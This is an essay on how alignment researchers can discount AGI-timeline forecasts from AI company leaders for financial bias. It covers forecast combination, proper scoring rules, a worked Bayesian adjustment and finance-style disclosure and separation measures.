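Park points out in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* that the method was designed for honest mistakes. A planner who wants approval and knows that the Treasury will add 39% can first cut her estimate by 28%. She would submit 20 months for the 28-month hospital, and the uplift would bring the estimate back to 28 months instead of the 39 the Treasury intended. The uplift would have to grow as planners adapted to it.

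### Combining forecasts

Averaging several forecasts is cheap and often works well, as Laster and colleagues found with economists' growth forecasts. But averaging removes only the errors that differ between forecasters. If n forecasters share a bias b, and their remaining errors are independent with standard deviation s, the typical error of their average is

√(b² + s²/n)

With the earlier bias of five years and scatter of six, adding forecasters soon stops helping.

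| Forecasters averaged | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 years |
| 4 | 5.8 years |
| 25 | 5.1 years |
| 100 | 5.0 years |

Adding a few forecasters with a different bias can improve a combined forecast more than adding many with the same bias. If one group is five years too early and another is three years too late, the average of the two groups is only one year too early.

Trimming means dropping the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging. Suppose five people forecast 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031 and 2060. The plain average is 2035.6, and the trimmed average is 2030. Trimming is sensible if the person who said 2060 misunderstood the question. But if the other four all have shares in AI companies, trimming discards the only forecast that might have offset their shared bias.

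Another option is to give more weight to forecasters who have been accurate. If the forecasters are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to 1 divided by each forecaster's average squared error. If one forecaster is typically off by two years and another by four, the weights are in the ratio 1/4 to 1/16, so the better forecaster gets 80% of the weight. The typical error of this weighted average is 1.8 years, compared with 2 for the better forecaster alone and 2.2 for a plain average.

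Stock analysts' accuracy persists enough for such weights to be useful. *Lured by the Consensus* (2014) found that investors pay too much attention to the consensus and react too little when the most accurate analysts change their recommendations.

Weighting needs a long record, though. If two equally good forecasters each have three past forecasts with known results, there is about a 28% chance that luck alone will make one look at least twice as accurate as the other and so get at least 80% of the weight. With thirty results each, this would almost never happen.

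Combining human forecasts with a model's can also reduce large errors, since people and models tend to make different mistakes. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, found that adding stock analysts' forecasts to a machine-learning model improved the model's forecasts and made extreme errors much less common.

### Paying for accuracy

The methods described so far adjust forecasts after the forecaster has made them. Proper scoring rules, such as those LEAP uses, instead give forecasters a reason to report the probabilities they actually believe.

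The Brier score is also proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance. If she reports 30%, her score will be 0.7² = 0.49 if it happens and 0.3² = 0.09 if it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she reports 60%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.30, which is worse because lower is better. Misreporting always raises the expected score by the square of the difference between the reported probability and the believed one, here (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09.

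An outside stake weakens this incentive. Suppose her employer pays her $10,000 × (1 − Brier score), but she also gains $20 for every percentage point she adds to her forecast. Exaggerating by ten points earns her $200 and costs her $100 on average. This is her best choice, so she reports 40%. If the accuracy payment were $100,000, she would exaggerate by only one point. The founder of an AI company may gain millions from a more exciting forecast, far more than any forecasting prize pays.

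Delay weakens the incentive further. If the $10,000 payment is twenty years away and she discounts the future at 5% a year, it is worth about $3,800 to her today. She would then exaggerate by 27 points and report 57%. Even a large and prompt payment might not correct what she sincerely believes, because paying more for accuracy did little to reduce self-serving predictions in laboratory experiments.

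Bets have similar limits. Someone who accepts an even-odds bet that AGI will arrive by 2030 probably thinks the chance is above 50%, but the bet doesn't show how far above. A wealthy founder could treat a $10,000 bet as cheap advertising. An employee whose shares would rise sharply if AGI arrives might bet against AGI as insurance, even though she expects it.

Prices for distant bets are hard to read as probabilities. A contract that pays $100 in ten years if AGI exists by then is worth only $61 today to a buyer who could earn 5% a year elsewhere, even if she is certain of being paid. A price of $55 could therefore reflect a belief that AGI is 90% likely by then. Paying interest on the money at stake would fix this, but the two sides would still need to agree on a definition of AGI and trust someone to settle the bet fairly.

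### Which requirements AGI dates fail

Estimating a bias takes many forecasts with known outcomes. If errors have a standard deviation of ten years, a researcher needs about 96 independent forecasts to estimate the average error to within two years with 95% confidence. But under any one definition, AGI can arrive only once. If it does, the outcomes of thousands of forecasts will become known at the same time, and one unexpected breakthrough could mean that nearly all of them predicted too late a date. They would then provide little more evidence about the forecasters' usual bias than a single forecast would.

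The AGI forecasts that have already failed are a misleading sample, because only forecasts of early dates can have failed so far. A forecast of AGI by 2025 was wrong, but a forecast of AGI by 2045 can't be scored yet. The average error of the failed forecasts would therefore show a bias towards early dates even if forecasters as a whole had none. The size of the errors is also still unknown, since a forecast of 2025 might turn out to be two years too early or thirty.

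A correction also assumes that the bias stays about the same. Van Binsbergen and colleagues found that analysts' bias rose sharply during the internet bubble and again in the financial crisis, so an investor who had measured it in ordinary years would have corrected too little in both periods. The bias in AGI forecasts could change just as much, because the money at stake has grown and companies have changed their definitions of AGI. If readers began to add three years to every company's date, companies could respond by naming earlier dates.

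Reference-class forecasting needs comparable cases, and forecasts in the cases available for AGI erred in opposite directions. Industry forecasts of self-driving cars were years too early, while expert forecasts of AI in mathematics were years too late. AGI also differs from hospitals and railways, where planners know what they have to build and nearly all projects get finished. Nobody has a full list of the steps to AGI, so there is no detailed schedule to adjust by a standard percentage.

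Of these methods, only averaging can work without any resolved forecasts, but it doesn't remove the shared bias. Forecasts for the next year meet more of the requirements, because AI test scores and company revenues provide new outcomes every few months. With enough outcomes, a researcher could estimate a company's bias on such questions, but couldn't assume that its AGI forecast has the same bias, since even stock analysts' errors changed with how far ahead they were forecasting.

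## How alignment researchers can weight a forecast from an AI company

Nobody can calculate the bias in AGI forecasts from past errors, because AGI hasn't arrived. But an alignment team must still decide how to respond when an executive says AGI is three years away. The team can guess the bias, write the guess down and check how much its conclusion depends on that guess. The process has six steps: restate the claim in a checkable form, identify the stake, separate evidence from testimony, correct for bias, widen the uncertainty, and combine the result with independent forecasts.

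### Restating the claim

In 2023 Amodei told Patel that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated human to someone who talked to it for an hour. In early 2025 he expected a datacenter full of geniuses by 2026 or 2027. The first forecast was about holding a conversation, and the second was about doing research as well as the best scientists. Some critics concluded that his date for AGI was moving back, but they were comparing forecasts of different abilities. Chatbots had arguably fulfilled the first forecast by 2025, and the second is still unresolved.

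Some forecasts are less impressive when restated in years. In 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean anything from five and a half years (two thousand days) to nearly twenty-five (nine thousand). A team that can't ask him what he meant should write down the whole range.

If the speaker gives no probability, the team has to assume one, and should check whether its plans would differ if "expects" meant 80% rather than 55%. The team also needs a definition of the forecasted capability that fits its decision. The AI Futures Project forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A team that builds tools for monitoring coding agents may care more about that date than about AGI's.

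### Identifying the stake and its direction

Whether a financial incentive favours an earlier or later forecast depends on who makes the forecast, to whom and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that, within a fortnight in June 2026, each company called for a global slowdown in frontier AI development, released a new flagship model and filed for a stock market listing. Forecasting that advanced AI would arrive soon could have helped them to sell shares, to persuade governments to act, or both. Researchers should therefore record the likely direction of the incentive for each statement, rather than once for each company.

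Alignment researchers should consider how soon the forecaster can sell her company shares, since the conflict of interest is strongest when she can sell before anyone checks the forecast.

### Separating evidence from testimony

Executives usually present forecasts such as "I expect AGI in three years" alongside test scores. The value of the forecast depends on who makes it, but a score that outsiders can reproduce is equally good evidence whoever publishes it. If an executive's forecast rests on a published result that the alignment researchers have already taken into account, it adds only what she knows privately.

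Evidence from a company can be unreliable too. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this until the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for conversation and submitted it to a public leaderboard, but the model it released was substantially different. Outside testers often get substantially lower scores than developers report. A score from an independent tester, on questions the company has never seen, deserves more weight than the company's own.

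Staff reports about their own productivity fall in between. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. People can evidently misjudge their own productivity by a wide margin even without a stake in an AI company.

The AI Futures Project faced this problem when it used Anthropic's staff surveys to forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder. The speed-up that staff reported from AI rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) argues that staff probably overestimate the speed-up, but that a constant exaggeration distorts the trend less than the level. If staff always report three times the true gain, a reported gain of 300% (4 times as fast) is really 100% (twice as fast), but the gain still grows twelvefold over the seven months.

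Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated the true speed-up at about 2 times, half the 4 times that staff reported. He assumed that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times, which puts it 21 months away. The staff's figure would have put it 13 months away, so halving the reported speed-up added only eight months. Discounting company data in this way is sensible, but it fails if the exaggeration is growing, as it might be at a company that is about to sell shares.

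### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Before hearing from an executive, a team estimates that AGI is 12 years away, with a standard deviation of 8 years (its prior). The executive says 3 years. The team thinks such forecasts are 4 years too early on average, and its estimate of that bias has a standard deviation of 3 years. Apart from the bias, it expects her forecast to miss by about 4 years in either direction.

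The team first adds the bias to the forecast, which gives 3 + 4 = 7 years. It then widens the uncertainty. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so the corrected forecast has a variance of 4² + 3² = 25, or a standard deviation of 5 years instead of 4. Finally, it averages the corrected forecast with the prior, giving more weight to the more precise of the two:

w = s² / (s² + n² + u²)

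new estimate = m + w × (f + b − m)

Here m is the prior estimate and s its standard deviation, f is the forecast and n the standard deviation of its noise, b is the number of years by which such forecasts are too early, and u is the uncertainty about b. If s = 8, n = 4 and u = 3, the forecast's weight w is 64 / (64 + 16 + 9), or 0.72. If m = 12 and f + b = 7, the new estimate is 12 + 0.72 × (7 − 12) = 8.4 years. Its standard deviation is s√(1 − w), or 4.2 years, down from 8.

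If the team had ignored the bias, the weight would have been 64 / (64 + 16) = 0.8 and the estimate 12 + 0.8 × (3 − 12) = 4.8 years.

If ten executives all say 3 years, their individual errors partly cancel, and the noise variance falls from 16 to 1.6. But they share the same bias, and the team is still just as uncertain about its size. The weight rises to 64 / (64 + 1.6 + 9) = 0.86, and the estimate moves only from 8.4 to 7.7 years. A thousand executives would move it only to 7.6. A team that ignored the bias would have moved from 4.8 to 3.2 years and been very confident in that estimate.

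### If the bias is zero, or runs the other way

The team may be wrong about the direction of the bias. Company leaders have predicted progress in self-driving cars and coding too early, but almost everyone predicted AI's progress in mathematics too late. Companies also sometimes give investors projections that turn out too low. In early 2025, Anthropic reportedly expected revenue of $34.5 billion in 2027. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone at $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. A revenue forecast is not an AGI forecast, but Anthropic underestimated its own growth even though it had reason to impress investors.

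The table repeats the calculation with different biases, each with an uncertainty of 3 years. The last column leaves out past dates, since AGI hasn't arrived yet.

| What the team assumes | Forecast after correction | New estimate | Chance of AGI within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has heard no forecast | None | 12.0 years | 13% |
| It ignores the possibility of bias | 3 years | 4.8 years | 48% |
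| Executives are 4 years too early | 7 years | 8.4 years | 19% |
| The same, with ten executives | 7 years | 7.7 years | 18% |
| No bias on average | 3 years | 5.5 years | 39% |
| Executives are 4 years too late | −1 year | 2.7 years | 61% |

The last row shows a limit of the method. The simple formula allows a corrected forecast of −1, which would mean that AGI arrived a year ago. Excluding past dates raises the estimate from 2.7 to 4.5 years, but only from 8.4 to 8.6 in the main example.

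The estimate therefore depends more on the assumed direction of the bias than on the number of executives. A team unsure of the direction can assign a probability to each case. If it gives 60% to forecasts being four years too early, 30% to no bias, and 10% to forecasts being four years too late, the weighted average of the table's figures is about seven years, with a 29% chance of AGI within five years.

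### Where the numbers could come from

The bias is the hardest number to choose. An estimate of 4 years with an uncertainty of 3 puts nearly all the probability between two years too late and ten years too early. That seems about right, because company leaders' forecasts have been six months to a year too early on coding and agents and more than five years too early on self-driving cars.

A smaller correction is also defensible. The AI Futures Project has rescored *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario, and finds that progress is running at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. The group doesn't work for an AI company, but its dates were close to those of company leaders. At 75% of the predicted pace, progress forecast to take 3 years takes 4, so the bias is one year and the team's estimate falls to 6.2 years.

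Researchers can base the prior on independent forecasts. In February 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus, an open forecasting site, was AGI by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. The median expert forecast in LEAP, the monthly survey, was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. A prior of 12 years lies between the two. A prior like LEAP's, with AGI 24 years away and a standard deviation of 19 years, would give an estimate of 8.1 years instead of 8.4. The later prior gives a slightly earlier estimate because it is so uncertain that the executive's forecast outweighs it.

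The assumed noise matters more. If the executive's forecasts still miss by 10 years rather than 4 after correction for bias, the estimate rises from 8.4 years to about 10. A reader who thinks executives know little more than anyone else about when AGI will arrive should assume more noise before arguing about motives.

Forecasts from independent panels also need wide error bars. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

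Some errors will come from factors that nobody included in the calculation. Eli Lifland, another of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, had moved an earlier model's date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030 to account for such factors, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. In the latest update, his colleague Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three methods gave him similar dates, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because he chose the inputs for all three.

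The independent forecasts also must not be influenced by the executive's. Metaculus users and LEAP panellists have heard what Amodei and Altman expect, and some have presumably moved their dates in response. A team that starts from their median and adjusts toward Amodei's forecast counts part of his forecast twice. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce errors in the same direction. They also point out that the companies spending the most on AI tend to predict the earliest dates, so the spending doesn't independently confirm the forecasts. Asking panellists what they would predict if no company leader had given a date might reduce the overlap, though few could answer reliably.

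### Which statements deserve more weight

A team should give more weight to clearly testable claims about the next year. If a lab's chief scientist says that next spring's model will complete two-day programming tasks half the time, the team might reasonably assume a bias of a few months instead of four years.

Statements against the speaker's interest also deserve more weight. If tobacco executives had said early on that smoking was very harmful, people would have been right to believe them. For an AI company raising money, the equivalent is admitting that a new model disappointed, or that AI has barely sped up the company's own research. But researchers have to identify the interest correctly. A warning of catastrophe in a prospectus like Anthropic's protects the company from lawsuits, even though it looks like an admission against interest.

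Published data that others can test deserve the most weight, because the speaker's motives no longer matter once someone else has repeated the measurement. Outsiders can't test much of the best evidence about AGI dates. Labs hold the records of how much research AI is doing, and Sarma and colleagues note that what outsiders know about it comes largely from lab researchers, who have a reason to emphasise AI's contribution. Until outsiders can check those records, a claim that AI has doubled a lab's research speed rests largely on the lab's word.

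### Should leaders' forecasts count at all?

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours has defended giving weight to forecasts from AI company leaders. He concedes that these leaders are selected for optimism and want to raise money, but argues that they have the best view of the next generation of models. They have also been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. He concludes that progress will probably be slower than they expect, "but maybe only by a few years".

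Critics of his position reply that talking up the product is part of a chief executive's job. They argue that nobody relies on crypto executives to forecast the price of crypto, or on Musk to say when Teslas will drive themselves. They see little reason to consult people with such strong incentives if independent experts and skilled forecasters are available. Some would make an exception for engineers speaking off the record.

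The tobacco comparison that critics also use is weaker than it looks, because tobacco executives were hiding a harm, whereas AI executives are forecasting what their own products will be able to do. Car makers are a better comparison. Anyone who wanted to know how fast cars would be in five years would probably ask them, among others, but they too have reasons to exaggerate, such as winning subsidies. This comparison supports giving AI companies' forecasts some weight, but discounting them for the incentive to exaggerate.

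Critics also have to say which outsiders to trust instead. They often cited superforecasters who in 2022 predicted that AGI was decades away, but the same group's forecasts about computing power and mathematics soon proved wrong.

The writer Dan Davies offers a stricter rule, which he learned in business school, that it is futile to "shade" a dishonest forecast downward. *Fibbers’ forecasts are worthless* applies his rule to AI companies and argues that a listener who doubts a forecaster's integrity can't use the forecast even as a starting point. She should check how the forecaster's past projections turned out, and ignore anyone with a record of lying.

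Davies is right about someone who will say whatever suits him, and the formula gives nearly the same answer, because the team has almost no idea how far such a person's forecast is from the truth. If the team's uncertainty about the bias is 20 years instead of 3, the forecast gets a weight of 13% and moves the team's estimate only from 12 to 11.3 years.

But his rule is too strict for a speaker who exaggerates by a fairly predictable amount, or who sincerely believes a date that is too early. Anthropic's spending suggests that Amodei mostly means what he says, so the team should discount his forecasts but still give them some weight. Musk's record on self-driving cars justifies giving his dates very little weight. The team should judge each person separately, since company leaders differ at least as much in reliability as in their predictions.

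### Judging motives instead of arguments

Another objection is that people who speculate about motives stop examining the argument. They can find a motive for almost any forecast, so finding one provides no evidence against it. A team that rejects a forecast because the forecaster owns shares learns nothing about whether the trend behind it will continue.

Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors" shows how easily readers can go wrong when they infer a motive from a forecasting error, even when the forecaster had no company to promote. In 2020 she estimated from the computing power of the human brain that transformative AI would probably arrive around 2050, and she later moved the date earlier. Much of the error came from the data available to her, because only one published study had measured how quickly algorithms were improving, and its figure turned out to be far too low. Some readers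 suspected that social pressure had led her to choose a respectable, distant date. The low figure doesn't fully rule that out, because she made other choices in her model and some of her later changes didn't depend on new data.

When a forecaster has published her reasoning, a team can assess it directly. If Amodei argues that scaling laws will hold for two more years, the team can examine the scaling laws, and his shares have no bearing on whether they hold. Motives matter when the team can't check the claim, as when an executive says that unreleased models have convinced her. They also matter when the reasoning is public, because even a sound argument can rest on a biased selection of facts.

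Researchers also risk discounting only the views they dislike. OpenAI's leaders have predicted AGI within a few years, but the company's reported revenue projections for 2029, of $100 billion to $120 billion, looked modest for a world with AGI. A believer in early AGI might say that OpenAI kept the projections low because investors wouldn't believe higher ones. A sceptic might say that the projections were honest and the AGI predictions were hype. Each accepts the statement that fits their view and explains away the other, so neither learns much from the company.

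Sceptics' organisations can also have a financial stake. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected when the Forecasting Research Institute summarised superforecasters as "bullish" about AI overtaking them. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that the full results are more nuanced and that the best approach combines superforecasters with AI. Good Judgment may well be right, but its business depends on clients continuing to want human forecasters.

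Discounting only one side's forecasts can shift a team's estimate by several years. Suppose the team in the example hears "3 years" from the executive and "25 years" from a professor who has built a career on doubting AI. If it adds four years to the executive's forecast but leaves the professor's unchanged, its estimate is 17.2 years. If it also assumes that the professor's forecast is four years too late, with the same uncertainty, the estimate is 13.7 years. A team can guard against this by writing down its discount for each type of speaker before it hears their forecasts.

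### Acting on dates that are unlikely

A team can think AGI within five years is unlikely and still be right to prepare for it. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to boarding a plane that 30% of experts say will explode. A passenger can reasonably refuse to board without believing those experts.

Suppose a team must choose between quick monitoring tools and a long theoretical programme. The tools are worth 100 points if AGI arrives within five years and 10 points if it doesn't. The theory is worth nothing in the first case and 40 points in the second. The two choices have equal expected value when the chance of AGI within five years is 23%, so the tools can be the better choice even if the team thinks there is a 75% chance that AGI will take longer.

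In the worked example, assuming a bias of four years gives a 19% chance of AGI within five years, which slightly favours the theory. Assuming no bias gives 39%, which clearly favours the tools. What the team works on therefore depends on its guess about executives' bias, so it is worth spending a few hours examining that guess.

Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of argument can justify almost any precaution. If the tools were worth 1,000 points instead of 100, a 3% chance of early AGI would be enough to justify them. Preparing too soon has a real downside, but it is hard to see because nobody can count the research that a team gave up. They recommend putting more effort into work that is useful whenever AGI arrives, such as better ways to evaluate models, and deciding in advance what evidence would prompt a change of plan. Their examples of such evidence include AI that can complete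 software projects lasting several weeks on its own and AI that does more than half of AI research.

A research field has an easier choice than a single team because some groups can work on tools while others work on theory. If nearly everyone is already preparing for 2029, the next team may do more good by preparing for 2040, even if it believes the executives' dates.

### Measures modelled on finance

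Individuals who hear a forecast can only guess at its bias, but companies and regulators could reduce the bias itself. They could try several approaches based on the rules for stock analysts.

| Measure for stock analysts | Possible version for AI forecasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing conflicts | Print the speaker's shareholding beside the forecast | Listeners still don't know how much to discount |
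| Certifying that a view is sincere | Sign a statement that the forecast matches internal plans | Does nothing about sincere over-optimism |
| Separating analysts from bankers | Keep a forecasting team away from fundraising | The chief executive will still give interviews |
| Publishing analysts' records | List every dated forecast and its result | Says little about AGI itself for now |
| Providing independent research | Fund outside panels and institutes | Outsiders can't see unreleased models |

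Disclosing shareholdings would take little effort and would help listeners distinguish a founder with billions at stake from an engineer on a salary. But affiliated analysts remained biased at banks subject only to the general rules, which included disclosure, and in some experiments advisers exaggerated more once listeners knew about their conflict of interest. Disclosure is therefore useful mainly as a supplement to stronger measures.

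Certification would be more effective if it referred to documents. An executive could certify that her public date is the one her company uses to plan hiring and datacenters. If that were false, the company's planning documents would be evidence of it. Companies would probably respond by giving vaguer dates, though, which are already part of the problem.

Separation is harder in an AI company than in a bank, where analysts and bankers are different people. The head of an AI company is usually both its most quoted forecaster and its chief fundraiser. A company could still set up a small forecasting team, pay it in cash instead of shares, and have it publish probabilities on fixed dates each quarter, so that the company couldn't time its forecasts to suit a share sale. The settlement with the large American banks is decent evidence that a package including separation can work, but nobody has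 tried anything like it at an AI company.

Outside panels are the most developed of these measures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes LEAP as a three-year survey, so the panel can build a track record and show how the same people change their minds. It is also a good sign that LEAP's organisers corrected their report after outside critics found a problem.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be "independent of the organizations whose futures they are predicting". They want universities, charities, governments and international partnerships all to host such work, so that it doesn't depend on one funder. They also propose tournaments on questions that resolve within six months to two years, with more weight given to forecasters who do well. The tournaments would quickly show who is good at predicting test scores, but the same people might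 not be good at predicting AGI. Sarma and colleagues consider how to weight long-range forecasts an unsolved problem.

An institution can take no company money and still not be neutral. Its donors may care mainly about AI risk, or its staff may hope for jobs at the labs. The RAND report illustrates how hard full independence has become. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its first draft. Its human authors checked and revised the text, and they say they saw no sign that the models' errors biased the analysis in one direction.

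The people furthest from the companies are the most independent, but they also know the least about unreleased models. Sarma and colleagues suggest that labs measure how much of their research AI is doing and share the results, in a standard format, with regulators or a trusted group of evaluators. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to embed outside evaluators in the company. If those evaluators could publish their own forecasts and held no shares, they would be closer than anyone so far to the unaffiliated analysts that AI forecasting lacks. A company that can choose or dismiss its evaluators could still influence what they publish, so someone else would have to appoint and pay them.
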